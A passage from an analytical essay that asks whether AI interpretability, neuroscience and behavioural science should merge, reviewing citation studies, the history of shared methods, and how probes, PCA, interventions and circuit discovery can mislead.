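where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the network does. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

A theory of training can predict how training will go without running it, as a toy case shows. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, and its loss is $(w-3)^2$. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance between $w$ and 3 by $1-2\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.1, the distance shrinks by a fifth each time. If $\eta$ is greater than 1, the distance grows and training fails.

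Nobody can do the same for a whole language model, but theorists hope to find laws for its overall behaviour, as physicists do for a gas without following every molecule. The proposed theory, called learning mechanics, already has some practical results. With the usual settings, the best learning rate gets smaller as a network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant, and engineers can now choose a learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one.

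Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A mathematical theory of training might help them check these assumptions by showing when training produces networks like this and when it doesn't. It might also explain why a circuit forms, much as evolution explains why an animal has a particular organ. In return, interpretability researchers can give theorists specific discoveries to explain. Neuroscientists can't offer this kind of help as easily, because they don't have the brain's learning rule written down or a complete record of what it learned from.

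The mathematics of training is too low-level to explain meaning. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs in a photograph, which is one reason people train networks to do it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. It predicts that researchers will need all three and encourages continued exchange with neuroscience, which is a good argument for adding learning mechanics to the other fields but not for replacing them.

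Hendrycks and Hiscott raise a more serious objection to the search for mechanisms itself. They think that AI models, like the weather, have too many interacting parts for anyone to explain them piece by piece. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might fill a paragraph. It would have to leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also point to the search's poor record. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results, including worse performance than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

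The article favours representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. It notes that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than any single part. The recommendation is not entirely neutral, since the article lists later uses of the method, such as making models more honest, as things "we" have done.

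A model's size is a weaker reason to doubt mechanistic explanations than it seems. It may well be impossible to explain a whole model in a paragraph, but researchers usually try to explain one ability at a time. Centaur has 70 billion weights, yet a short formula predicted people's choices between two products about as well. Mechanistic explanations can also catch unusual cases. Quirke and Barez used their account of a small addition network to identify a rare kind of sum that the network got wrong. The record on large models is a better reason for doubt, and it may justify spending less on the search for complete mechanisms.

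Hendrycks and Hiscott want interpretability researchers to begin with high-level patterns, as psychologists do. They suggest that a useful "MRI for AI" would resemble a real brain scan, which shows the regions involved in a task but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. Following this advice would mean borrowing more from psychology and brain imaging than Olah does, so Hendrycks and Hiscott make little case for keeping the fields separate.

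### Joining results without merging fields

Sciences can also make progress while remaining separate. In *Beyond reduction*, Craver argues that neuroscientists combine their work as a "mosaic", in which each field adds constraints on a shared description of a mechanism and no field has to absorb another. He argues that they do not follow an older model of unity in science, in which researchers would eventually explain psychology in terms of neurobiology, neurobiology in terms of chemistry, and so on down.

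His best-known example is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons after strong or repeated stimulation. *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints* (2020) describes how researchers found it in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Other researchers then knew which cells to examine, and they discovered that calcium flowing into those cells plays a crucial role. The anatomical result narrowed the search for a molecular one without requiring the anatomists to do the chemistry themselves.

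Keeping the fields separate can be better than merging them, because agreement between two methods is stronger evidence if the methods don't share the same weaknesses. Probes and decoders, for example, can be misled by the same kind of correlation, so researchers who all relied on them could agree and still be wrong. An independent behavioural test might reveal the mistake.

Others doubt that the pieces fit together as well as Craver thinks. Sullivan (2008), in *The multiplicity of experimental protocols*, points out that laboratories often use different procedures to study what they call the same thing. In one experiment she discusses, an adult mouse met a young one for two minutes and again 24 hours later. Normal adults spent less time investigating the young mouse the second time, but mutants with low levels of the protein CREB investigated it as much as before, apparently because they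 did not remember it. Sullivan argues that this explanation holds for that laboratory's results, but not automatically for those of a laboratory with a different procedure, let alone for social memory in general.

The same concern applies to comparing people with language models, since GPT-3 showed a distance effect for animal sizes but not for plain numbers. Someone who combines the "distance effect" in people's response times with the "distance effect" in a model's confidence may be combining two different things. Levy (2016), in *The unity of neuroscience*, makes the opposite objection, that Craver's ideal is too modest. He thinks neuroscientists should, if possible, look for common principles, such as computations that recur in many parts of the brain.

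de Regt and colleagues describe a case from the earth sciences that separates joining results from merging fields. Where a river reaches the sea, it may split into two branches. Geomorphologists, who study how landforms develop, and engineers worked out when both branches survive and when one takes most of the water and sediment until the other is nearly abandoned. Geologists, meanwhile, studied how rivers abandon old channels and carve new ones, using the deposits left behind. Early this century, researchers recognised that an unstable split is an important part of how a river changes its course. The results now fit together, but the groups still have different questions, timescales and techniques.

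Specialised training is a good reason to keep the fields separate. de Regt and colleagues argue that scientists need theories and models they can use with ease. One test is whether they can see roughly what a model implies without exact calculations, an ability that depends heavily on training. A geomorphologist can judge how a river branch will respond to extra sediment, while a geologist can reconstruct past conditions from layers of rock. If everyone had to learn both skills, they might become worse at each.

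This weakens the last step of the argument for a joint science. Even if no single field can explain a neural network at all of Marr's levels, researchers can combine their results without merging the fields. But someone has to notice that the results are related. In the river case, people could see the connection because some of the geologists' deposits came from well-known historical rivers with unstable splits. Without such an overlap, two groups can spend years studying parts of the same process under different names.

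## How far apart the fields are

Supporters and opponents of a joint science both assume that the fields are separate now. If they weren't, there would be little left to join. Researchers can partly check this assumption by counting citations between the fields and tracing where each field got its methods.

### A common start

Psychologists played a large part in the early history of artificial neural networks. In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a simple learning network that he offered as a model of how a brain might store information. In the 1980s, another psychologist, David Rumelhart, helped to popularise backpropagation, which engineers still use to train language models. This method works out how much each weight contributed to a network's error, so that training can adjust all the weights at once.

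Building intelligent machines then became a discipline of its own, with its own aims, as the neuroscientist Renato Duarte describes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). Neural networks remained the main approach, under the new name "deep learning" from the mid-2000s, but Duarte thinks their resemblance to the brain is now mostly conceptual. He also thinks neuroscience has contributed surprisingly little to how the AI systems behind recent successes work. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, fits this account because its inventors were trying to improve machine translation. Another essay in The Transmitter, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, predicts that AI researchers will probably keep moving away from neuroscience as a source of inspiration.

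Neuroscience and AI have separated more in their ideas than in their people. David Sussillo, the computational neuroscientist interviewed in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, and also has an appointment at Stanford. The magazine suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while findings from neuroscience may still help AI in the long term.

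### Tools in one direction, old ideas in the other

Duarte concludes from an analysis of citations that the link between neuroscience and AI is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscientists take mostly tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts.

Citations can link two fields even when researchers in one don't follow current work in the other. A neuroscientist can cite a deep network used to track a mouse's paws on video without knowing how the network finds a paw, and an engineer can cite Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 experiments on vision in cats without having read any neuroscience from the past half-century. Under the proposals for a joint science, researchers would go further and use each other's current findings and standards.

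The editors of Frontiers in Neuroscience's *NeuroAI* section do not consider standard machine-learning analyses of neural data that yield no insight into neuroscience.

Two commentaries on Duarte's article in The Transmitter give a more generous view of the connection. In one, the computational neuroscientist Kimberly Stachenfeld argues that neuroscience has a substantial footprint in AI because the absolute number of AI papers it inspires is rising. AI research has grown so quickly that this number can rise even as the share of papers falls. For example, if 500 of 10,000 AI papers drew on neuroscience in one year and 2,000 of 100,000 did ten years later, the number would quadruple while the share fell from 5 to 2 per cent. The number would matter more to a neuroscientist looking for collaborators, and the share to someone who wants to know whether a typical AI researcher reads neuroscience.

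The other commentary argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI, and suggests tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. Sussillo would be one of them, whatever his papers cite. But a history of individuals is hard to turn into a measurement, because naming a few people who crossed over doesn't show how many of their colleagues learned anything from them.

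### How AI has spread inside neuroscience

AI has reached some subfields of neuroscience more than others. In *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, Fontaine (2025) examined 855,691 papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2020. About 3 per cent of them (26,374) had an AI term in the title or abstract.

Fontaine used a language model trained on scientific papers to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers with similar wording got similar lists. He then compressed the lists into two dimensions to make a map and divided it into nine subfields with a clustering program. Three of the subfields contain more than four-fifths of the AI papers.

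To find out whether AI had changed how researchers in each subfield think, Fontaine also drew a network of concepts, linking any two that labelled the same paper. He measured centrality by repeatedly removing the concepts with the fewest links. The last concepts left score 1, and those removed first score close to 0.

| Subfield | Share of AI papers | Average centrality of AI concepts at first appearance | In 2020 |
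|---|---|---|---|
| Brain networks and neurological disorders | 36.1% | 0.57 (1970) | 0.20 |
| Neurobiological mechanisms of the central nervous system | 24.1% | 0.33 (1970) | 0.10 |
| Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial networks | 22.5% | 1.00 (1983) | 0.34 |
| Gliomas and muscle wasting | 5.8% | 0.37 (1974) | 0.12 |
| Eyes and vision | 3.7% | 0.43 (1970) | 0.14 |

AI concepts moved towards the edge in every subfield except Parkinson's disease, which had only four such concepts. Fontaine concludes that neuroscientists can apply AI almost anywhere, but that it has not been a source of new concepts in most subfields. This agrees with Duarte's view that neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI.

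The decline in centrality is less striking than it looks, though, because the score is an average over all AI concepts, and the mathematical subfield had 1,062 of them by 2020. Many were probably names of particular techniques that few papers mention. Adding such names lowers the average even if "artificial neural network" stays at the centre. Comparing AI concepts with other concepts that entered a subfield at the same time would show whether AI became more marginal.

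Fontaine also measured how widely each paper's influence spread over the map:

$$\text{spread} = \frac{1}{d_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} d_j^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of papers that cite the paper, $d_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th of them, and $d_{\max}$ is the distance to the farthest paper on the map. If three papers cite it from distances of 1, 5 and 7, and the farthest paper is 10 away, the spread is 0.5. If all three are at a distance of 1, the spread is 0.1.

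From the 1990s onwards, AI papers generally had a narrower spread than other neuroscience papers. Their spread had briefly been wider around 1976, when interest was high in expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules, and again around 1989, when interest was high in trainable networks. But only 13 per cent of the AI papers date from before the 1990s, so those peaks may partly be noise. The spread fell sharply for AI papers published between 2014 and 2016, as the use of deep learning was growing rapidly in other sciences. Nearly three-quarters of the AI papers from 2015 and 2016 came from the mathematical subfield or the one on brain networks and disorders, and papers in both tend to be read mostly in nearby fields.

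Distances on the map are only approximate, because reducing 768 dimensions to two loses a great deal of information. On average, only 10.8 per cent of a paper's 100 nearest neighbours in the original data were still among its 100 nearest on the map. Broad regions survived better. Fontaine could guess a paper's topic area from its neighbours about 70 per cent of the time before the reduction and 51 per cent afterwards, with 68 areas to choose from. The citation patterns depend less on exact distances. In the larger subfields, most of the papers that cited an AI paper came from the same subfield. Fontaine compares the mathematical subfield to an echo chamber.

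This counts against expecting computational neuroscientists to connect the fields, since the mathematical subfield is roughly where they work. An earlier study by Fontaine and colleagues, *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2024), similarly found that a specialised group of people does most of the AI research within neuroscience.

Neither study can establish how far neuroscience is from machine learning as a whole. Fontaine's data leave out conference proceedings, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work, and end in 2020, before most research on the internal parts of large language models. Publication has grown since then. The research tracker ETO counts 3,993 English-language articles on AI and neuroscience from 2019 to 2024 with an author in India, 2,868 with one in the United States and 2,839 with one in China. The yearly numbers rose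 by 254, 57 and 144 per cent respectively. But a hundred more papers that use a standard network to classify brain scans would raise these totals without bringing the fields any closer. The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page reports that the most-cited neuroscience papers of the past 30 years reflect the surge in AI research, but a paper can collect thousands of citations from papers in its own field.

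### Two groups with the same models

The best-documented separation is inside machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe in *Mechanistic?* how two communities came to study the insides of language models using similar methods but with little contact between them.

By 2016, researchers in natural language processing were studying how networks represent grammar. They held their first dedicated workshop in 2018, and by 2020 a major language-processing conference had a track for interpretability. That year, Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" while working on image-recognition networks, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. His approach was new in image research, but in 2021 he and his colleagues turned to language models, where other researchers already had similar goals.

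Machine-learning researchers rarely looked at language-processing papers. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at one leading machine-learning conference in 2020 cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any of the main language-processing conferences. Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability also came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that understanding AI could reduce the danger it poses to humanity. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and many language-processing researchers didn't know they existed.

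When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, the older group complained that they were presenting familiar ideas as discoveries. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year for reinventing probing. The boundary between the two groups' work was also hard to justify technically. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but left out ROME, a method for editing facts in a model. Yet the ROME paper relies on activation patching, and Nanda credited that paper with inventing the technique.

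Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. Some researchers use it only for explanations that identify causes inside a network, and others for any study of a network's internals. It can also refer to work by the community that grew up around Olah's research, or to all interpretability research. Their evidence is mainly particular papers and public complaints, and both have published in the older tradition, so they show that the division is real but not how much duplicated work it has caused.

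The division had begun to narrow by 2024. Language-processing researchers were adopting the "mechanistic" label, partly because students and funders liked it. They were also often invited to speak at meetings on mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic researchers were submitting more work for peer review, though seldom to the specialised language-processing venues. *Unboxing the Black Box* still made the complaint about neglected history in 2025. Some newer work draws on more distant fields. Cacioli, for example, uses psychophysics, and Hu and colleagues draw lessons from research on vision. These are individual papers, so they aren't evidence of what most interpretability researchers read.

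The episode is evidence against the idea that shared methods will bring fields together. The two groups had the same models, complete access to them and many of the same techniques, yet they missed each other's work for years. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have less in common than these two groups did.

### Borrowed, inherited or reinvented

Two fields may use similar methods because both inherited them from an older source, so the similarity does not necessarily show that the fields have been in contact or that one wastefully reinvented the other's work.

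Probes are the clearest example. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues scanned people looking at faces, houses, cats and other objects. They showed that the pattern of activity over many voxels, the small blocks into which a scanner divides the brain, indicates which kind of object a person is seeing. Neuroscientists later called this multi-voxel pattern analysis. About fifteen years later, language-processing researchers began using probes to recover grammatical information from the activity of artificial networks. When both methods are linear, they compute the same kind of weighted sum, over voxels in the brain and over units in the network.

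Language-processing researchers may not have got the idea from neuroscience, even though it appeared there earlier. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher published a way to distinguish iris species using a weighted sum of flower measurements, and statistics students have learned such methods ever since. Both groups could easily have got the idea from a textbook. Better evidence of borrowing would be a citation, a term taken from the other field, or an author who had worked in it.

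Researchers who inherit a method from a common source may still have to learn its pitfalls separately. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many early probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so researchers had to devise better comparisons. They add that newer probes in mechanistic interpretability face many of the same criticisms, including the lack of causal evidence. The drawback of separation is fairly clear here, since the neighbouring community had already published the warnings.

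Representational similarity analysis is a more plausible example of a method borrowed from another field. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how similar American states were in shape, either from their outlines or from their names alone. The two sets of judgements agreed closely, which suggested that people's mental images preserved the relations between the shapes. Kriegeskorte and colleagues cited this work when they introduced representational similarity analysis to neuroscience in 2008, and an idea from behavioural science became a standard tool for studying brains. In language research, however, Saphra and Wiegreffe trace similar comparisons to distributional semantics, which studies a word's meaning through the words that occur near it. This kind of analysis may therefore have reached artificial networks by more than one route.

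Researchers can quickly lose track of where a method came from, as they did with activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use in neural networks to two papers from 2020, two years before the ROME paper that Nanda credited. One of the 2020 papers adapted causal mediation analysis, which psychologists and other social scientists use to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. A psychologist might ask whether therapy improves sleep by reducing worry, much as an interpretability researcher asks whether changing a word alters a model's answer through a particular attention head.

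Methods related to sparse autoencoders appeared earlier in both neuroscience and language processing. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field found that a program trained to describe natural images with few active elements learned features resembling those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Language-processing researchers had used sparse representations by 2018. Mechanistic researchers did a lot of work on sparse autoencoders after promising results from Anthropic in 2023. They may have knowingly built on the earlier research, so calling their work a rediscovery would require checking what they had read and cited.

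### What would settle the question

Citations are an imperfect record of influence. Researchers may cite a paper to criticise it, or out of politeness, and they stop citing ideas that everyone takes for granted. Few engineers who use backpropagation cite Rumelhart, for example. A passing reference to Hubel and Wiesel in an introduction also counts as much as a citation of the recent finding that an experiment was designed around.

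Behavioural science is the largest gap in this evidence. The case for joining the fields covers all three, but Fontaine maps AI within neuroscience, Duarte compares neuroscience with AI, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups within machine learning. Their main results don't show how much psychologists influence interpretability.

A more useful study would start with a sample of interpretability papers and sort their references by field, including psychology and animal behaviour. One simple measure is the E–I index:

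$$\text{E–I} = \frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

where $E$ is the number of references to other fields and $I$ is the number to the authors' own. A paper with 34 references to machine learning and 6 to other fields scores −0.7, on a scale from −1 (all internal) to 1 (all external). The score means little without a comparison, because a large field offers more of its own papers to cite. Researchers could compare it with the score that would result if authors chose at random from all relevant papers, or with the scores of two fields that people agree are well connected.

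The study would also have to record what each reference was cited for, such as a tool, a concept, a recent finding or a warning about a method. It should look at the authors' degrees, previous jobs and co-authors, which would pick up the influence of people like Sussillo. Checking whether neuroscientists and psychologists cite interpretability research would show whether they use its findings.

Even a very low score would not prove that the separation does harm, since people in two fields may ignore each other's work because it has little to offer them. To test for harm, researchers could collect interpretability claims that later failed, identify what went wrong, and search older work in neuroscience and psychology for descriptions of the same errors. They would need to include claims that held up and search without knowing which had failed, because in hindsight almost any result can seem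 to have been foreseen in some old paper. If relevant warnings turned up much more often for the failed claims, interpretability researchers would have a practical reason to read more widely.

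## Whether the shared tools yield true explanations

Neuroscience offers interpretability researchers methods as well as warnings. If a method is unreliable, the fields that share it will also share its errors. One way to check a method is to try it on a system whose mechanism researchers already understand.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, which engineers understand completely. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two stored numbers, then fetches the next. An earlier project had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its switching transistors. They treated the transistors as neurons and three video games (Donkey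 Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours, and analysed the simulation data as if they had come from a brain.

They first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 186 stopped only one. A transistor does something much simpler than run a particular game, such as helping to add two digits, so it would be a mistake to call the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors". Perhaps only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction while it starts up. Every transistor needed for that instruction would then seem specific to Donkey Kong, and testing a different set of games would change the result.

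Other standard methods also found patterns, some of them real. One such method, Granger causality, tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another.

| Method | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Measuring what each transistor responds to | A few respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples shown have no direct role in setting the brightness |
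| Averaging activity within a region | Rhythms that differ between regions, much like brain rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality | The registers, which are small stores for numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall there is no influence the other way | They influence each other |
| Reducing all activity to six dimensions | Some dimensions follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

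No one could work out from these results that the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions. Jonas and Kording had complete data, so more recordings would not have helped.

Jonas and Kording consider the objection that a brain is not a processor. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and typically have far more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. They reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, and they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

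They also concede that their experiments were crude. They simulated only the start of each game, which involves many operations at once. If the chip had run a program that did nothing but add, damage to the adding circuit would have been much easier to interpret. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty, since almost any task an animal can do involves many processes. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because the researchers could then have looked for one.

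Another objection is that Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program on the cartridge, which Jonas and Kording never damaged. A brain or an artificial network stores much of what it has learned in its own connections, so damaging them might reveal more about a particular ability. The objection weakens the comparison for the damage experiments, but not for the misleading responses to brightness or the rhythms.

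### A feature that the network uses but the analysis misses

An artificial network resembles a brain more closely than a processor does, because it learns. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input. One question depended on an easy feature, which the network could compute as a weighted sum, and the other on a hard feature that no weighted sum could capture. The network learned to answer both questions perfectly on new inputs. But in the layer just before the answers, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in activity and the hard feature for only about 5 per cent.

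A simplified version shows why this matters. Let the easy feature $e$ and the hard feature $h$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally common. The layer has two units, with activity

$$(\sqrt{10}\,e,\; h)$$

so their variances are 10 and 1. The next layer can recover either feature without error from the sign of one unit. Both features therefore matter equally to the network's answers.

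Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activity varies most. Here the first direction follows the easy feature and accounts for 10/11 of the variance, or 91 per cent. A researcher who keeps just enough directions to reach 90 per cent will keep only the first and lose the hard feature entirely.

Representational similarity analysis does hardly any better. The squared distance between the activity patterns for two inputs is

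$$d^2 = 40E + 4H$$

where $E$ is 1 if the inputs differ in the easy feature and 0 if they do not, and $H$ does the same for the hard feature. With many inputs of each kind, these distances have a correlation of 0.995 with $E$ and only 0.10 with $H$. The analysis would suggest that the network cares about one feature and almost ignores the other.

In the real network, learning order was part of the cause. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the activity. Training on the hard feature first narrowed this gap in activity but did not close it.

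A network can also compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of two lights is on could have one unit for "only the left" and another for "only the right". Or it could have a unit for "at least one" and another for "both", and subtract the second from the first. In the first design, activity is the same whether both lights are on or both are off, and in the second, it is the same whichever single light is on. The two networks therefore give identical answers, but neither one's activity can be reconstructed from the other's.

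This can make comparisons between systems very misleading. Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained only on easier tasks than like other networks trained on the same hard ones. Neuroscientists often set the noise ceiling by how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. If two people compute something important in incompatible ways, a model could reach that ceiling without computing it.

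Lampinen and colleagues found this bias in several kinds of artificial network. They don't know whether brains have it too, but the finding gives neuroscientists reason to check. Interventions would only partly help, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on by using the same analyses that missed the weak feature. Characterising the system's behaviour as completely as possible is more promising. A researcher who knew that the network could answer the hard question would know that the feature had to be there, and could train a probe to find it.

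### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity seemed related to the task. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many voxels at once. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on an inactive brain will produce about 500 false alarms.

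*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the equivalent problem in artificial networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests removes some of these errors, but others remain because researchers compare their results with guessing when they should compare them with results from a random network.

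Researchers trained probes to tell from the activity of the language model BERT whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. At every layer, the probes on the trained model did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than the probes on the random copies. Even random weights give each word its own pattern of activity, so a probe can learn which patterns go with "terrible" and which with "wonderful". The probe's success is then little evidence of what BERT learned in training.

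Other findings partly held up in the comparison. When the probes identified parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. In another model, probes recovered the locations of places from their names. Using only the model's initial representations of the words, they accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. After these representations had passed through layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the final layers. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what was in its initial word representations.

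The proposed test is simple. If $k$ of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Neuroscientists would have trouble running this test because they can't make randomly connected copies of a brain.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar and treats underdetermination as the deeper problem. Its example is a tiny network in which two units, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who sets B to 0 finds that A alone reproduces the network's behaviour and concludes that A is the circuit. Someone who starts by setting A to 0 concludes that the circuit is B. Both explanations fit perfectly and are equally simple.

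A different intervention distinguishes between them. With the input at 0, the researcher sets A to 1, and the output becomes 1. If B were the whole circuit, the output would have stayed at 0. Setting B to 1 rules out A as the whole circuit in the same way, so the correct circuit contains both units.

Researchers therefore need to report every explanation that fits and how uncertain each is, and then look for interventions that distinguish between them. It was obvious which interventions to try in the tiny network, but finding them in a large one may take most of the effort.

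### How hard it is to find a circuit

There may also be too many possible circuits to check. A network of 20 neurons has about a million different groups of neurons that could form the circuit, and a network of 300 has more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A search method might avoid checking them all, much as a satnav finds a short route without trying every road.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether such shortcuts can exist. One problem they analysed is to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. They proved that many versions of this problem are NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem. The problem stays hard when restricted to shallow networks,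 and for many versions even an approximate answer is hard to find.

*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) makes a similar claim about explaining minds through their circuits. If the claim is right, neuroscientists could not avoid the problem by recording from every neuron.

These worst-case results show that no method is likely to be fast on every possible network, including those built to be difficult. Networks from ordinary training might be much easier. Planning the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard in general, yet companies find good routes every day. The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* calls the barriers to finding circuits "insurmountable", which is a stronger claim than the proofs support.

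Adolfi and colleagues defend the worst-case approach by arguing that nobody knows enough about real networks to say which cases are typical. They also point to experiments in which circuits failed to reproduce a model's behaviour. Such failures would be expected if the problem were hard in practice, but poor methods could also produce them.

The easier problems they identify may be the most useful part of their work. One is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without, even if some of its other neurons are unnecessary. A researcher can list the neurons in any order and remove them from the end. The whole network works and an empty one does not, so at some point removing one more neuron must break the behaviour. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit, and the last of them is one it cannot do without. By halving the search range with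 each test, the researcher can find such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests.

### When interventions mislead

Researchers usually address doubts about correlations with interventions, but these can also create illusions. *Trading places* describes "localization illusions", in which an intervention leads researchers to wrongly attribute a function to one part of a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that this can happen when an intervention activates a pathway the network wasn't using.

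Imagine a network that chooses between "is" and "are". Unit D is $+1$ for plural subjects and $-1$ for singular ones, but no later part of the network uses it. Unit C can change the verb, but stays at 0 in all ordinary sentences. A researcher who studies the sum D + C finds that it tracks whether the subject is plural. She then gives the network a plural sentence and shifts both units equally until their sum matches its value for a singular one. D falls from 1 to 0, C falls from 0 to $-1$, and the verb changes. The network normally gets the subject's number from somewhere else, but this result makes it look as if she has found where that information is stored.

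The essay also describes illusions from low-dimensional summaries, which can fit a model's behaviour on familiar data but fail on new data. For the earlier network with an easy and a hard feature, a summary containing only the easy one would predict every answer if the two features always agreed in the researcher's data. It would start to fail on data where they disagreed.

Another difficulty is that the rest of the system can react to the intervention. Hu and colleagues compare two examples. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. In language models, removing an attention head often has less effect than expected, because later parts of the model partly make up for the loss. How much they compensate depends on the input.

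The two experiments mislead in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues explain that suddenly silencing the finch brain region also disrupts the circuits that receive its signals, so the region may look more essential to singing than it is. Removing the attention head has a smaller effect than the head's normal contribution. If the head normally adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and later parts add 2 extra points when it is missing, removing it lowers the score by only 1 point.

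The language model compensates while processing a single input, with its weights unchanged, whereas a bird recovers over a longer period in which its brain can change. The bird's recovery is harder to interpret because the damaged region may have contributed to the song even if other regions later took over. In the language model, a researcher can measure the full loss of 3 points by removing the head while holding the later parts at their normal values, but no one can hold everything downstream of a region constant in a living bird.

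Neuroscientists can still study compensation by combining interventions. In mice preparing a movement, both sides of a frontal brain area show activity that predicts which movement will follow. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the normal pattern of activity soon returned, but when they silenced both, it had not returned by the time the mouse had to move. This suggests that each side can restore the other's activity. Silencing only one side would have left this unclear, just as switching off only one unit did in the tiny network with two copies of its input.

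### Do the failures count against joining the fields?

One could read these failures as a reason to keep the fields separate. Principal component analysis, representational similarity analysis and many encoding models all give more weight to signals that vary more, so researchers in both fields could miss the same weak feature and wrongly agree that it was absent.

On the other reading, the failures show why neuroscientists need artificial networks. Jonas and Kording want neuroscientists to test their methods on man-made systems before trusting them on brains, and Lampinen and colleagues think trained networks are useful for the same purpose. *Trading places* is pessimistic about the tools of both fields, but still says the exchange between them has been very valuable, if only for exposing the tools' limits.

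The second reading is more convincing, because keeping the fields apart would not improve the methods. Neuroscientists used them before interpretability researchers did, and without artificial networks they would have fewer ways to discover the methods' errors. But this supports a fairly narrow kind of cooperation, in which researchers test one another's methods, and doesn't show that a merged field would produce better explanations. The case for including behavioural scientists is somewhat stronger, since Jonas and Kording wanted tasks that isolate one function, and Lampinen and colleagues wanted a fuller account of behaviour.

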